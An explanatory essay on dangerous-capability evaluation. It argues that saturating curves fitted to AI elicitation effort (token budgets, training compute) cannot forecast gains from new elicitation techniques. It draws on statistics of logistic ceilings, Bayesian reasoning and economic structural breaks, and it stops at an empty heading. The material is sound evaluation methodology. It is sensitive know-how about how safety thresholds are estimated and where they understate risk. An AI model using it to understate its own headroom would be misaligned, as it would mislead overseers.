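# Why saturating curve fits miss regime changes from new elicitation techniques

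## Elicitation effort and the curves fitted to it

Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out what a trained AI model can do. How well a language model does a task depends on the prompt, the tools attached to it, the time and number of attempts it gets, and any light further training for that kind of task. Companies and public institutes that test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, therefore track how scores rise as they put more effort into elicitation. The rise often slows, and an evaluator can then fit a curve that must level off and treat its upper limit as the most the model can do. But that limit applies only to one way of using the model. People keep inventing new ones, so a forecast based on the limit can fail even if the curve was fitted correctly.

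### An agent with a growing token budget

The simplest case is an agent working through a set of tasks. An agent is a language model connected to a program that runs its commands. The model writes a command, reads the result, and then writes the next one. Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text about as long as a short word. Tokens cost money, so evaluators cap how many an agent may use.

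In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set those caps far higher than usual. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Their main experiment ran six models on five sets of tasks, including TerminalBench, a set of 86 command-line tasks scored by automatic tests. Each model made ten attempts at every TerminalBench task, with up to 10 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and keep working between submissions. The program confirmed that it had saved each answer, but told the agent whether the answer was correct in only half the attempts.

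To turn these runs into a curve, McFadyen and colleagues noted for each attempt i its final score s_i and the token count κ_i at which the agent first reached that score. An attempt counts as zero before κ_i and as s_i from then on. The curve at t tokens is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of s_i over all attempts with κ_i ≤ t

Suppose that of four attempts, one succeeds after 200,000 tokens, one after 900,000, one after 6 million, and one never succeeds. The curve jumps to 25% at 200,000 tokens, to 50% at 900,000, and to 75% at 6 million, and stays there.

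The *technique*, which McFadyen and colleagues call the protocol, is everything that stayed the same as token use grew: the prompt, the agent program and its tools, the summarising, the permission to resubmit, and the rule for choosing which answer counts. When they changed that rule to credit only the first or the last answer of each no-feedback attempt, instead of the best one, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. *Effort* is whatever increases while the technique stays fixed. Here it is tokens; elsewhere it may be attempts, staff hours or the computing used for further training. The *returns curve* is the score as a function of effort under one technique.

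Technique and effort can be hard to separate. An agent can use a million tokens on one long attempt or split them across ten short ones, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains, and the two approaches can give different scores. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats running n attempts and keeping the best as an elicitation strategy. Once an evaluator has fixed that strategy and the rule for picking the best attempt, n can measure effort, but changing the rule creates a new technique. METR also cautions that a curve read off single long runs may not match one built from separate runs at different budgets, because an agent that knows its budget may plan around it.

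When someone changes the technique, for example by rewriting the agent program or giving the model a debugger, the returns curve changes too. This is a *regime change*, after which the points gathered earlier no longer describe the performance people can reach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a computer security case in which techniques including tools and written-out reasoning raised performance on a benchmark by up to twenty times.

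### Three formulas

An evaluator who has measured results at a few budgets has to pick a formula to estimate results at larger ones.

The log-sigmoid comes from research on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted it to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, with C as the computing spent on this training:

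R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score the curve starts from when effort is very small, and A is the score it approaches when effort is very large. Cmid is the effort at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets the steepness. When C is far above Cmid, the remaining gain is roughly (A − R0)(Cmid/C)^B, so each tenfold increase in effort removes about nine tenths of it if B = 1 and about two thirds if B = 0.5. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of C, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Khatri and colleagues chose it over a power law because the fits were more stable and because such curves suit a score that cannot exceed 100%.

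The saturating exponential also has an upper limit but gets there sooner:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)(1 − e^(−C/τ))

Here τ (tau) is the effort needed to reach about 63% of the total gain. Repeated attempts produce a curve of this form. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is a saturating exponential in N with τ close to 1/p when p is small. With p = 0.1, ten tries give a 65% chance and 44 tries give 99%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected share of a suite solved as the average of 1 − (1 − R)^N over its tasks, where R is each task's success rate. If half the tasks have p = 0.1 and the model can never solve the rest, the suite follows a single exponential with A = 50%. Real suites mix many success rates, so their curves are sums of exponentials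 and keep rising for longer than a single exponential fitted to the early points.

The log-linear form has no upper limit at all:

R(C) = R0 + B_lin × log(C/Cref)

R0 now means the score at a chosen reference effort Cref, and B_lin is the gain each time effort is multiplied by the base of the logarithm. Every doubling of effort adds the same number of points, without limit. A percentage can't rise past 100, so for percentage scores the formula can only describe part of the curve. For scores with no maximum, such as how many times faster an agent makes a program run, METR also mentions the power law, under which every doubling of effort multiplies the score by the same factor.

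In an invented example comparing the three curves, both saturating curves start at 10%, approach 60% and pass through 35% at one million tokens. The log-sigmoid has B = 1, and the log-linear curve matches the log-sigmoid's height and slope at one million tokens.

| Tokens | Log-sigmoid | Saturating exponential | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 26.7% | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| 1 million | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
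| 2 million | 43.3% | 47.5% | 43.7% |
| 10 million | 55.5% | 60.0% | 63.8% |
| 100 million | 59.5% | 60.0% | 92.6% |

Between half a million and two million tokens, the log-sigmoid and log-linear curves differ by less than half a point, a gap that ordinary noise would hide. At 100 million they differ by 33 points. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted both forms to two real reinforcement-learning runs of the same 14-billion-parameter model. Both forms accounted for over 99% of the variation on average. They then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the run trained on mathematics and code flattened, as the log-sigmoid predicted.

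A *saturating fit* is a fitted curve that must flatten towards a finite limit, as the first two do. That limit, A, is its *ceiling*, and it is always relative to a technique. Khatri and colleagues wrote the condition "fixed model and training data" under their equation and found that different training recipes level off at different values of A. McFadyen and colleagues qualify their token curves in the same way, noting that weak gains under their protocol do not rule out larger ones with other agent programs, tools or ways of dividing up the tokens.

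### Why evaluators want a ceiling

Saturating fits are appealing partly because the ceiling reduces a whole curve to one number that does not depend on how much elicitation effort the evaluator used. METR describes a similar common practice of reporting the score at the point where the curve is nearly flat, and points out that this number does not exist if the curve never flattens. AISI notes that a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound.

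The stronger reason is that an evaluator tests a model today, but the decision based on that test has to hold until the next one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and sets alert thresholds intended to give warning if the model might reach such a level before the next assessment. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say a margin is needed because nobody can run evaluations constantly. They want to avoid a situation where a developer releases a model widely, someone later discovers a new technique, and the model's safeguards turn out to have been inadequate. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) had raised the same concern and suggested that developers build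 a safety buffer into their release decisions.

R_k(C) is the score under technique k at effort C. A fitted curve estimates R_k(C) at larger C with k unchanged, and its limit is the ceiling A. The decision depends on the most anyone could get from this model during the period, which is the largest value of R_k(C) over every technique k that somebody with access will have before the period ends, and every effort C that this person can apply. The technique already tested is one of those techniques, so at equal effort this maximum can't be lower than the tested technique's score. The *headroom* is the distance from the measured score up to what some other technique could reach, now or later. An evaluator can estimate A perfectly and still be badly wrong about the headroom.

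One may object that the second question has no definite answer. Shah and colleagues concede much of this, since there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task and so no clear point at which elicitation should stop. They base the standard on what a motivated bad actor would plausibly do. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, observes that developers increasingly ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" rather than what a model's absolute limit is. Similarly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must elicit at least as well as the state of the art and match the capabilities of potential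 misusers.

Naming the actor and the period makes the question answerable in principle and shows that the gap between the two questions varies from case to case. Google's framework says that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk, except in research on AI itself, where Google does not expect any outside group to try much harder than it does. According to Goemans and colleagues, gains from spending more computing on a model's answers follow emerging regularities and look fairly promising to forecast, but gains from better tools and agent programs are harder to extrapolate. This distinction matters more for forecasting, and in the terms used above it means that effort is easier to forecast than technique.

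In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) asked whether a treaty capping training compute would still work if models could compensate by using more tokens. Scores flattened beyond some number of tokens in every release period, and Ruiloba Portilla concluded that, if the trend holds, a given amount of training compute limits what extra tokens can add. This conclusion extends to all future ways of spending tokens, but the data come only from those in use when people ran the benchmarks. In the same data, the curves shift upwards from one half-year to the next, and the most useful token budget generally grows. Some of this shift comes from newer models rather than new techniques, but it is still a reason not to treat the flat part of any one period's curve as permanent.

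### Three things called a plateau

A flat returns curve is a plateau for one model under one technique, with effort on the horizontal axis. McFadyen and colleagues tested for flatness by converting the gain over the last doubling of tokens to a gain per tenfold increase, and they counted the curve as flat if the result was below one percentage point. A curve can pass this test for mundane reasons, such as a turn limit or a timeout. Ceiling forecasts start from this kind of plateau, which a new elicitation technique can end without any change to the model. The extent of the flat part has also shifted. In cybersecurity tests, AISI found that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets.

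A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compare the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard with the gap that chance alone would produce. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow, and they found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated. Saturation is a limit of the test, so a model may keep improving after its score stops rising, and the results would then not show the effect of a better technique. When the leading scores are close together but well below the top, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and they note that it can end after a shift such as the arrival of reasoning models or models that use tools.

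The word can also mean slowing progress across successive models, plotted against release date or training computing. People often infer from this, as they do from a single model's returns curve, that results in general will improve more slowly because one way of improving them is slowing down. Reports of a "scaling wall" spread in 2024, when the returns to training ever larger models seemed to be shrinking. Goemans and colleagues recount that the first reasoning models appeared late that year and owed much of their success to spending more computing on each answer.

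## Why the ceiling is hard to estimate even when the technique stays the same

If an evaluator keeps the model and the technique fixed and raises only the token budget, there is a single returns curve and, if it flattens, a single true ceiling. That ceiling is still hard to estimate because the lower part of an S-shaped curve contains very little information about its top. Fitting software will often print a ceiling even when it has data from only the lower part.

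*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the ceiling is hard to estimate. Its examples are quantities that grow over time, such as epidemics and the spread of new technologies, but the mathematics also applies to elicitation because the log-sigmoid is a logistic curve, the standard S-curve in this kind of forecasting, when effort is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The logarithm of effort replaces time, the steepness B replaces the growth rate, and the total gain A − R0 replaces the paper's ceiling, L.

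### Growth and damping

They describe every S-curve with one equation:

y′ = k H(y) y

y is the current level, y′ is how fast it is rising, and k is the growth rate. The damping term H equals 1 when y is zero and falls to 0 as y approaches L. While H is close to 1, y grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, which is exponential growth. As H falls, that percentage shrinks, and growth stops when H reaches 0. In the logistic curve, H = 1 − y/L, a straight line from 1 down to 0, and y rises fastest at the midpoint, L/2.

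Estimating the ceiling therefore means finding the level at which H reaches zero, while measurements at low levels show H only at low levels. For a logistic curve that is enough in principle. It has three unknowns (the growth rate, the ceiling and the position of the midpoint), and three error-free measurements determine them. But this works only because the straight line ties the early part of H to the late part, and a real process need not follow a straight line. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which the tie is missing:

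H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

This H stays at 1 until y reaches L/2, then falls linearly to 0 at L. Below L/2 the curve is a pure exponential, unaffected by L. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are therefore identical until the level reaches 0.5, where the curve with ceiling 1 begins to fall below the exponential. Even with infinitely many error-free measurements below 0.5, no one could tell which of the three curves produced them. The ceiling is not *identifiable* from such data, because different ceilings produce the same observations.

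Data up to the midpoint do not determine the ceiling either. In another of their examples, four curves follow the same logistic path up to the midpoint, at a level of 0.5, where H is also 0.5. From there H falls with a slope of −1, −1.5, −2 or −3, which puts the ceiling at 1, 0.83, 0.75 or 0.67.

Mixed populations produce effects similar to those of these damping terms, though the terms may look contrived. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population split into two groups, with 10% and 90% of the people. In one version, most of the larger group was immune. In the other, none of it was, but its infected members took ten days to become infectious. The case counts in the two versions matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply.

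A benchmark can mix easy and hard tasks in the same way. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the model has a 10% success rate per attempt on half the tasks and can never solve the rest, so the ceiling is 50%. Suppose a second benchmark is identical except that the model has a 0.1% success rate per attempt on the harder half. After 44 attempts per task, the score is 49.5% on the first benchmark and 51.7% on the second, and both curves look almost flat. After 1,000 attempts per task with the same technique, the first score is 50%, while the second is 82% and still rising toward 100%.

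### Which measurements carry the information

Even if the curve really is logistic, noise makes the ceiling hard to recover from early data. Statisticians express this with Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. For one measurement with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the information about L is

(∂y/∂L)² / σ²

where ∂y/∂L is how much the expected measurement moves when the ceiling moves by one unit. Sandberg and colleagues cite a 2018 calculation by Daly and colleagues for a growth curve of this type. Early data were sensitive to the growth rate and almost insensitive to the ceiling, and after the midpoint this reversed.

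Measurements near the ceiling of a logistic curve give far more information about the ceiling than earlier ones do. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) gives the derivative of the curve's value, y, with respect to its ceiling, L. For a curve that starts near zero, this derivative soon comes very close to (y/L)². If the true ceiling were one point higher, a measurement taken at 10% of the ceiling would rise by only a hundredth of a point, one at the midpoint by a quarter of a point, and one at 90% by about 0.8. Because information depends on the square of the derivative, one measurement at 90% of the ceiling gives as much information as about ten at the midpoint or more than 6,500 at the 10% level. These figures assume the favourable case in which the evaluator already knows the growth rate and the starting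 level.

When the growth rate is unknown as well, errors in it can offset errors in the ceiling. Sharp and colleagues took a logistic curve that others had fitted to regrowing coral, with a ceiling of about 80% of the sea floor covered. They generated 30 noisy measurements from the curve at chosen dates and tried to recover both the growth rate and the ceiling. With half the measurements at 2.7 years and half at 6.8 years, the region of plausible values was extremely wide. The curve had reached about 83% of its ceiling by the later date, but a slower curve with a higher ceiling passes through nearly the same two levels. The region shrank when some of the 30 measurements came from 11 years, where the curve is almost flat. Sharp and colleagues call a parameter structurally identifiable if perfect data would be enough to estimate it, and practically identifiable if the available noisy data are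 enough. The coral ceiling was structurally identifiable in every case, but without late data it was only barely practically identifiable.

In elicitation, late data also take the most effort to collect. Under a log-sigmoid with B = 1, reaching 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much effort as reaching half of it, and with B = 0.5 it takes 81 times as much. An evaluator who stops when the budget runs out will usually stop before collecting the measurements needed to determine the ceiling.

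### Simulations with a known answer

Sandberg and colleagues tested how well the ceiling can be estimated when the curve is known to be logistic. The true curve had a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at time 0. They measured it at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about the sampling error of a score near 50% on a test of 100 tasks. The true levels at those times run from 0.007 to 0.27, so the noise was larger than the first three. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior (a spread of plausible values chosen before seeing the data) and gives more weight to values that fit the data better. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

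Both averages make the task look easier than it is. The prior spread the ceiling evenly between 0 and 2, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have guessed 1, the correct value. The individual estimates varied, with a standard deviation of 0.14 when the growth rate was unknown and 0.19 when it was known. Combining this scatter with the bias gives a typical error of about 0.18 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. Knowing the growth rate therefore removed most of the bias but did not make individual forecasts more accurate. Sandberg and colleagues add that the uncertainty within any one trial is far larger than these averages suggest.

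Without a prior to keep the estimate within bounds, the fit may fail completely. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook used the same curve and noise, with 16 measurements at random times and a standard fitting program. The program returned an error with data from −5 to −2, and again with data up to the midpoint. Adding more points in the same stretch did not help. With data up to time 2, when the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the program returned ceiling estimates ranging from 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated runs. With data up to time 3, at 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Most runs came closer than these extremes, but an evaluator has only one run and can't tell where in the range it falls. For a log-sigmoid with B = 1, times 2 and 3 correspond to about 7 and 20 times the effort at the midpoint.

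When a program returns a ceiling from early data, it tends to be about twice the current level. A logistic curve has its midpoint at half its ceiling, and a fit to data that have barely begun to slow tends to put the midpoint near the last measurement. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemics, the estimated midpoint moved with the date of the forecast until the real midpoint, around day 20. Similarly, an evaluator who had seen a gain of 15 points would forecast a total gain of about 30, and after seeing 30 would forecast about 60. A fitted ceiling that rises each time new data come in is therefore a sign that the data do not yet determine it.

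Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound if damping starts weak and strengthens as the level rises. If damping is already strong at low levels, the estimate is more likely to be too high. They also pass on a suggestion by the forecaster Theodore Modis to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the highest ceiling.

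Forecasts of real epidemics have been too low. Sandberg and colleagues describe a July 2020 paper that fitted a logistic model to COVID-19 and predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By the time they wrote, the count was at least ten times higher. Some of that error came from later waves that the model left out, not from the difficulty of fitting the curve. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, just as a solve rate can't pass 100%, but knowing the limit isn't enough to predict how far below it the curve will level off.

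### What the confidence interval leaves out

Fitting software usually reports a confidence interval for the ceiling. This interval is calculated as if the chosen formula were true, and it shows how far the ceiling could move before the curve no longer matched the data. It therefore covers measurement noise but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. Choosing a logistic curve because it has only three parameters does not add information missing from the data, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

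Choosing between two common S-curves can change the forecast. Franses, in *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves*, notes that the two can look alike during part of the growth, although the logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint and the Gompertz curve is not. A logistic curve rises fastest at 50% of its ceiling, while a Gompertz curve rises fastest at about 37%. If growth is fastest at a score of 30%, the logistic ceiling is 60% and the Gompertz ceiling is about 82%, so an interval of a few points around either estimate would exclude the other.

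A better statistical test for choosing the formula would help, but early data often can't support one. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth models that forecasters had recommended and sorted them into three classes by when growth turns from speeding up to slowing down. On simulated data, they could identify the right class more easily than the best model. They then combined the forecasts of several models, which tended to beat the individual forecasts. An evaluator can do the same with returns curves, but if the combination includes a formula without an upper limit, such as the log-linear one, it still gives a forecast at 10 million or 100 million tokens but no finite ceiling.

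A saturating formula always has a ceiling, so the ceiling it produces is not evidence that the curve saturates. Cheng and colleagues fitted such a formula to their reinforcement-learning runs and did not allow a ceiling above 100%. For the run trained on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was exactly 100%, although the model had so far reached only 87%. The fitted ceiling on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench was also 100%, with a midpoint far beyond the end of the data. Both fits stopped at the limit the researchers had set, and Cheng and colleagues write that such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

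The estimated ceiling can depend as much on how effort is measured as on the formula. Cheng and colleagues fitted the log-sigmoid to the same scores twice, once with effort in hours of computing and once in training steps. For the run trained on mathematics and code, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 48.5% by hours and 38.0% by steps. The model had scored 36.7% at the last point in the fit, so the remaining gain was about 12 points by hours and just over one by steps. On the other benchmarks, the two ceilings differed by three points or less.

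Goodness of fit did not help in choosing between a curve with a ceiling and one without. The log-sigmoid and log-linear fits both explained over 99% of the variation on average and about 85% to 99% on single benchmarks, and neither was consistently better. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of this training, that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a short stretch of progress, with an error that shrinks as the square of the stretch's length. The two should therefore fit almost equally well over such a stretch.

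When Cheng and colleagues extended the runs, predictions held up well for the mathematics benchmarks and the average but were less dependable for coding and planning. Even the extended runs stopped at nearly twice the compute used for the fit, so they can't show which law holds at ten or a hundred times the original compute. The ceiling depends on that law because it is the performance approached as compute grows without limit.

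### Runs that come close to their ceiling

The estimate can be good when the data come from far enough up the curve. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning first. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right step from a wrong one. Training began with a lookahead of one, which increased by one each time the model reached 98% accuracy. Effort here is the computing spent on training. The score is the largest lookahead the model has mastered, and it has no built-in maximum.

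They fitted a power law, which has no ceiling, and the saturating exponential with one extra shape parameter. They then estimated an interval for the ceiling by refitting the saturating curve to resampled blocks of the data.

| Model | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling | Interval | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 82 | 78–83 | 91% |
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 51 | 49–57 | 90% |
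| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 324 | 304–404 | 75% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 235 | 175–315 | 57% |

The two runs near their fitted ceilings have narrow intervals, and the other two have wide ones. Huang and colleagues judge the lower bounds to be well determined, but the upper bounds for Qwen3-0.6B and Pythia-2.8B are not, and they widened substantially when the resampling used longer blocks. A curve that is still rising rules out ceilings just above its current level, but a slight bend is compatible with many higher ceilings. The upper bound matters more to a safety evaluator, because it shows how capable the model might become. Huang and colleagues caution that neighbouring points on a single training run are not independent, so readers should treat the intervals as descriptive and not as true 95% intervals. The intervals also depend on the saturating formula, because every refit used it.

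A saturating exponential with this extra parameter can match a power law almost exactly if its ceiling is high enough, so it would fit the existing data at least as well. For a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 70% of the completed stages and predicted the rest. For Pythia-1.4B, the typical error was 0.7 steps of lookahead with the saturating curve and 16 with the power law. The saturating curve's advantage was much smaller for Qwen3-0.6B, whose run was further from levelling off, with typical errors of 17 and 24 steps respectively.

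A second test used the number of training steps that each stage took, because errors in that quantity are closer to independent. For Pythia-2.8B, the two formulas now predicted equally well. The fitted ceiling had risen so far that the saturating curve had become a power law, so the data could not be used to estimate a ceiling. For Pythia-1.4B, the saturating curve still predicted better, but its advantage was statistically significant only with the split at 70%.

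There is evidence besides the fit that Pythia-1.4B was flattening. Its last five stages used about 42% of the run's compute, and the compute needed per stage was still rising when training ended. Khatri and colleagues successfully extrapolated a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, which is further evidence that forecasts for a fixed technique can work. An evaluator with data like these can reasonably use the fitted ceiling, with an interval wide enough to allow for other formulas. For Pythia-1.4B that ceiling is a lookahead of about 82, which Huang and colleagues describe as specific to the model and the training procedure.

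## Why data from one technique cannot predict the next

An evaluator can know the current technique's ceiling almost exactly and still be badly wrong about the headroom, because scores from one technique carry no information about the others unless the evaluator assumes a link between them.

### What the scores can change

Technique 1 is the current technique, and θ1 (theta one) stands for everything that determines its scores: the starting score R0, the ceiling A1, the midpoint Cmid, the steepness B and the size of the noise. At some unknown date τ, someone introduces technique 2, whose parameters θ2 include a ceiling A2. The evaluator has n scores, y1 to yn, all obtained with technique 1 at efforts C1 to Cn.

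Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values. Each score is the height of technique 1's curve at that effort plus noise, so the likelihood is

p(data | θ1, τ, θ2) = p(y1 | C1, θ1) × … × p(yn | Cn, θ1) = p(data | θ1)

Neither τ nor θ2 appears on the right. Moving the arrival date from next month to next century, or A2 from 45% to 95%, leaves the probability of every observed score the same. Bayes' rule then gives

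p(θ1, τ, θ2 | data) ∝ p(data | θ1) × p(θ1, τ, θ2)

If the prior treats τ and θ2 as independent of θ1, the last term splits into p(θ1) × p(τ, θ2). Summing over all values of θ1 leaves

p(τ, θ2 | data) = p(τ, θ2)

So the scores do not change the evaluator's beliefs about the next technique. Those beliefs do change slightly as time passes, because the evaluator knows that technique 2 has not arrived yet, which rules out every date before today. But the same dates are ruled out whether the evaluator has ten scores or ten thousand.

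The safety decision depends on the best ceiling at the end of the period it covers, on date H:

A_best = the larger of A1 and A2 if τ ≤ H, and A1 otherwise

More measurements of technique 1 shrink the uncertainty about A1 towards zero, but no measurement of technique 1, at any level of effort, reduces the uncertainty that comes from τ and A2. This is worse than the coral example, where measurements from the flat part of the same curve settled the question.

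A good fit is also no evidence for or against a better technique arriving within the year, because the observed scores are equally probable either way. This holds even if the residuals, the differences between the scores and the fitted curve, are tiny and show no pattern. Large or lopsided residuals are only a reason to doubt the formula for technique 1. Successful extrapolation to higher effort is not evidence about a better technique either, because the new scores also come from technique 1.

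Two hypotheses that fit the past data equally well can still lead to different forecasts. In *Robust Forecasting*, Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2020) find that the forecasts agree in some standard economic models but differ in many other settings. In one of their examples, a break occurs at the moment of the forecast. Even a forecaster who knew the past parameters exactly would face a set of possible forecasts, one for each break that seems plausible. They recommend choosing the forecast whose worst result over that set is least bad. The forecaster still has to decide which breaks to include, and can't settle that from the old data.

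### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent's true returns curve is a log-sigmoid that starts at zero, with a ceiling of 40%, a midpoint of one million tokens and B = 1. The evaluator measures five points:

| Tokens per attempt | 0.25 million | 1 million | 4 million | 16 million | 64 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8.0% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 37.6% | 39.4% |

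If each score has a standard error of one point, and the evaluator knows that the curve starts at zero, the fitted ceiling also has a standard error of about one point. Its 95% interval runs from 38% to 42%. Suppose the model would need stronger safeguards if it could score above 60%. That threshold is about 20 standard errors above the fitted ceiling, so according to the fit, the model has almost no chance of reaching it.

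Now suppose that before the test the evaluator had assumed a 30% chance that one better technique would arrive during the period. Its ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere from 40% to 90%, whatever technique 1 turned out to do. The five scores change neither assumption. The chance that the best ceiling passes 60% is therefore

0.30 × (0.90 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

or 18%. If the evaluator pays for a hundred times as many attempts, the interval for technique 1's ceiling narrows to between 39.8% and 40.2%. The standard deviation of the best ceiling is 13.9 points before the extra attempts and 13.9 points after them, and the chance of passing 60% is still 18%.

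The 18% refers to the limit of the curve, which nobody reaches with a finite budget. If the new technique had the same midpoint and steepness as the old one, the chance of someone scoring above 60% with 64 million tokens would be about 17%.

The answer depends on the assumed 30% chance of a new technique and the assumed range of ceilings. With a 10% chance of a new technique, the answer would be 6%, and with a 50% chance it would be 30%. Technique 1's scores are equally compatible with all three chances, so the chance has to be estimated from other evidence, such as how often new techniques have arrived in the past. An evaluator who reports only the fitted ceiling is in effect setting the chance at zero.

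### Two series with the same past

Computer-generated data let researchers compare two futures that follow the same past. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) present a program that generates such data. In one experiment, they generated sets of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long, then regenerated them from the same random seeds with a single jump in level added at a chosen month. The jump was three times the series' typical standard deviation, and the two versions were bit-for-bit identical before it.

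Three forecasting methods then predicted the last 18 months of both versions. In one setting the jump fell inside those 18 months, so each method received exactly the same history for the two versions. The same input gives the same forecast, or the same spread of forecasts if the method uses random numbers. The forecast must therefore be wrong for at least one version. In each month after the jump, the two true values differ by the size of the jump, s, and for any forecast f and true values y and y + s,

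|f − y| + |f − (y + s)| ≥ s

A forecaster can split this error between the two versions but can't remove it, however long the shared history is.

The methods did differ in how well they adjusted to a jump that came before the forecast and so was already in their data. The simplest, which repeats the values from a year earlier, was unaffected unless the jump fell within the last year of data. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was strongly affected by jumps inside that window and hardly at all by older ones. A statistical method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy after any jump at least six months old, and it was far more accurate than the other two when the jump was six months back.

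### Shifts in economic forecasting

Economists call a jump of this kind a location shift, meaning a change in the level around which a variable moves in the long run, such as a 5% unemployment rate (Economics Observatory). According to *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010), unexpected location shifts are the main reason economic forecasts sometimes turn out much worse than a model's past performance suggested. A change of technique shifts the ceiling in a similar way.

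Their calculation gives the forecaster every advantage: the right model, exact parameters and accurate data up to the day of the forecast. Reduced to one variable without a trend, the model is

expected change = −a × (x − μ)

where x is the current value, μ is the long-run level and a is the share of the gap that closes each period. If the level moves to μ* just after the forecast, the expected error is a × (μ* − μ). Say that a fifth of the gap closes each quarter and the long-run unemployment rate moves from 5% to 7%. The forecast for the next quarter will then be 0.4 points too low on average. The one for the following quarter will be too low by the same amount, and so on until the forecaster changes the model. A longer history would not reduce this error, since the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the past.

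Clements and Hendry also show that a forecaster can, on paper, write a model that does not break. In simplified notation it is

y_t = φ1 × x_t + φ2 × x_t × D_t + noise

D_t is a switch that equals 0 up to date τ and 1 afterwards. φ1 describes the old relationship between x and y, and φ2 describes how it changes. In data from before τ, the switch is always 0, so the term with φ2 vanishes and nobody can estimate φ2. An evaluator could add the technique to the formula for a returns curve in the same way, but the new term would also vanish in data from before the technique.

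Simple forecasting rules can recover quickly after a shift. Clements and Hendry discuss one that expects the next change to equal the last one. Because it uses only the newest data, it soon adjusts to the new level, while a more careful model keeps making the same error. But if the shift comes after the forecast is published, the rule does no better than the careful model. Clements and Hendry write that the rule "closely tracks outcomes after the event" and does not really forecast. *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy* (Hendry and Mizon, 1999) states more generally that no method is robust to unexpected breaks that happen after the forecast. An evaluator can likewise drop the old scores and refit as soon as someone runs a new technique. That improves the next forecast, but a company may already have released the model based on the earlier forecast.

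Statistical tests for breaks can't give advance warning. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) surveys methods that are applied to data already containing the break, and under the usual assumptions only observations close to a break help to date it. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) compares a model's errors on new data with its earlier errors, so the failure has to begin before the test can detect it. Casini adds that the length of a period of poor forecasts need not be related to the length of the accurate period before it, so a long record of accurate forecasts is no reason to expect a brief failure.

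### The Lucas critique

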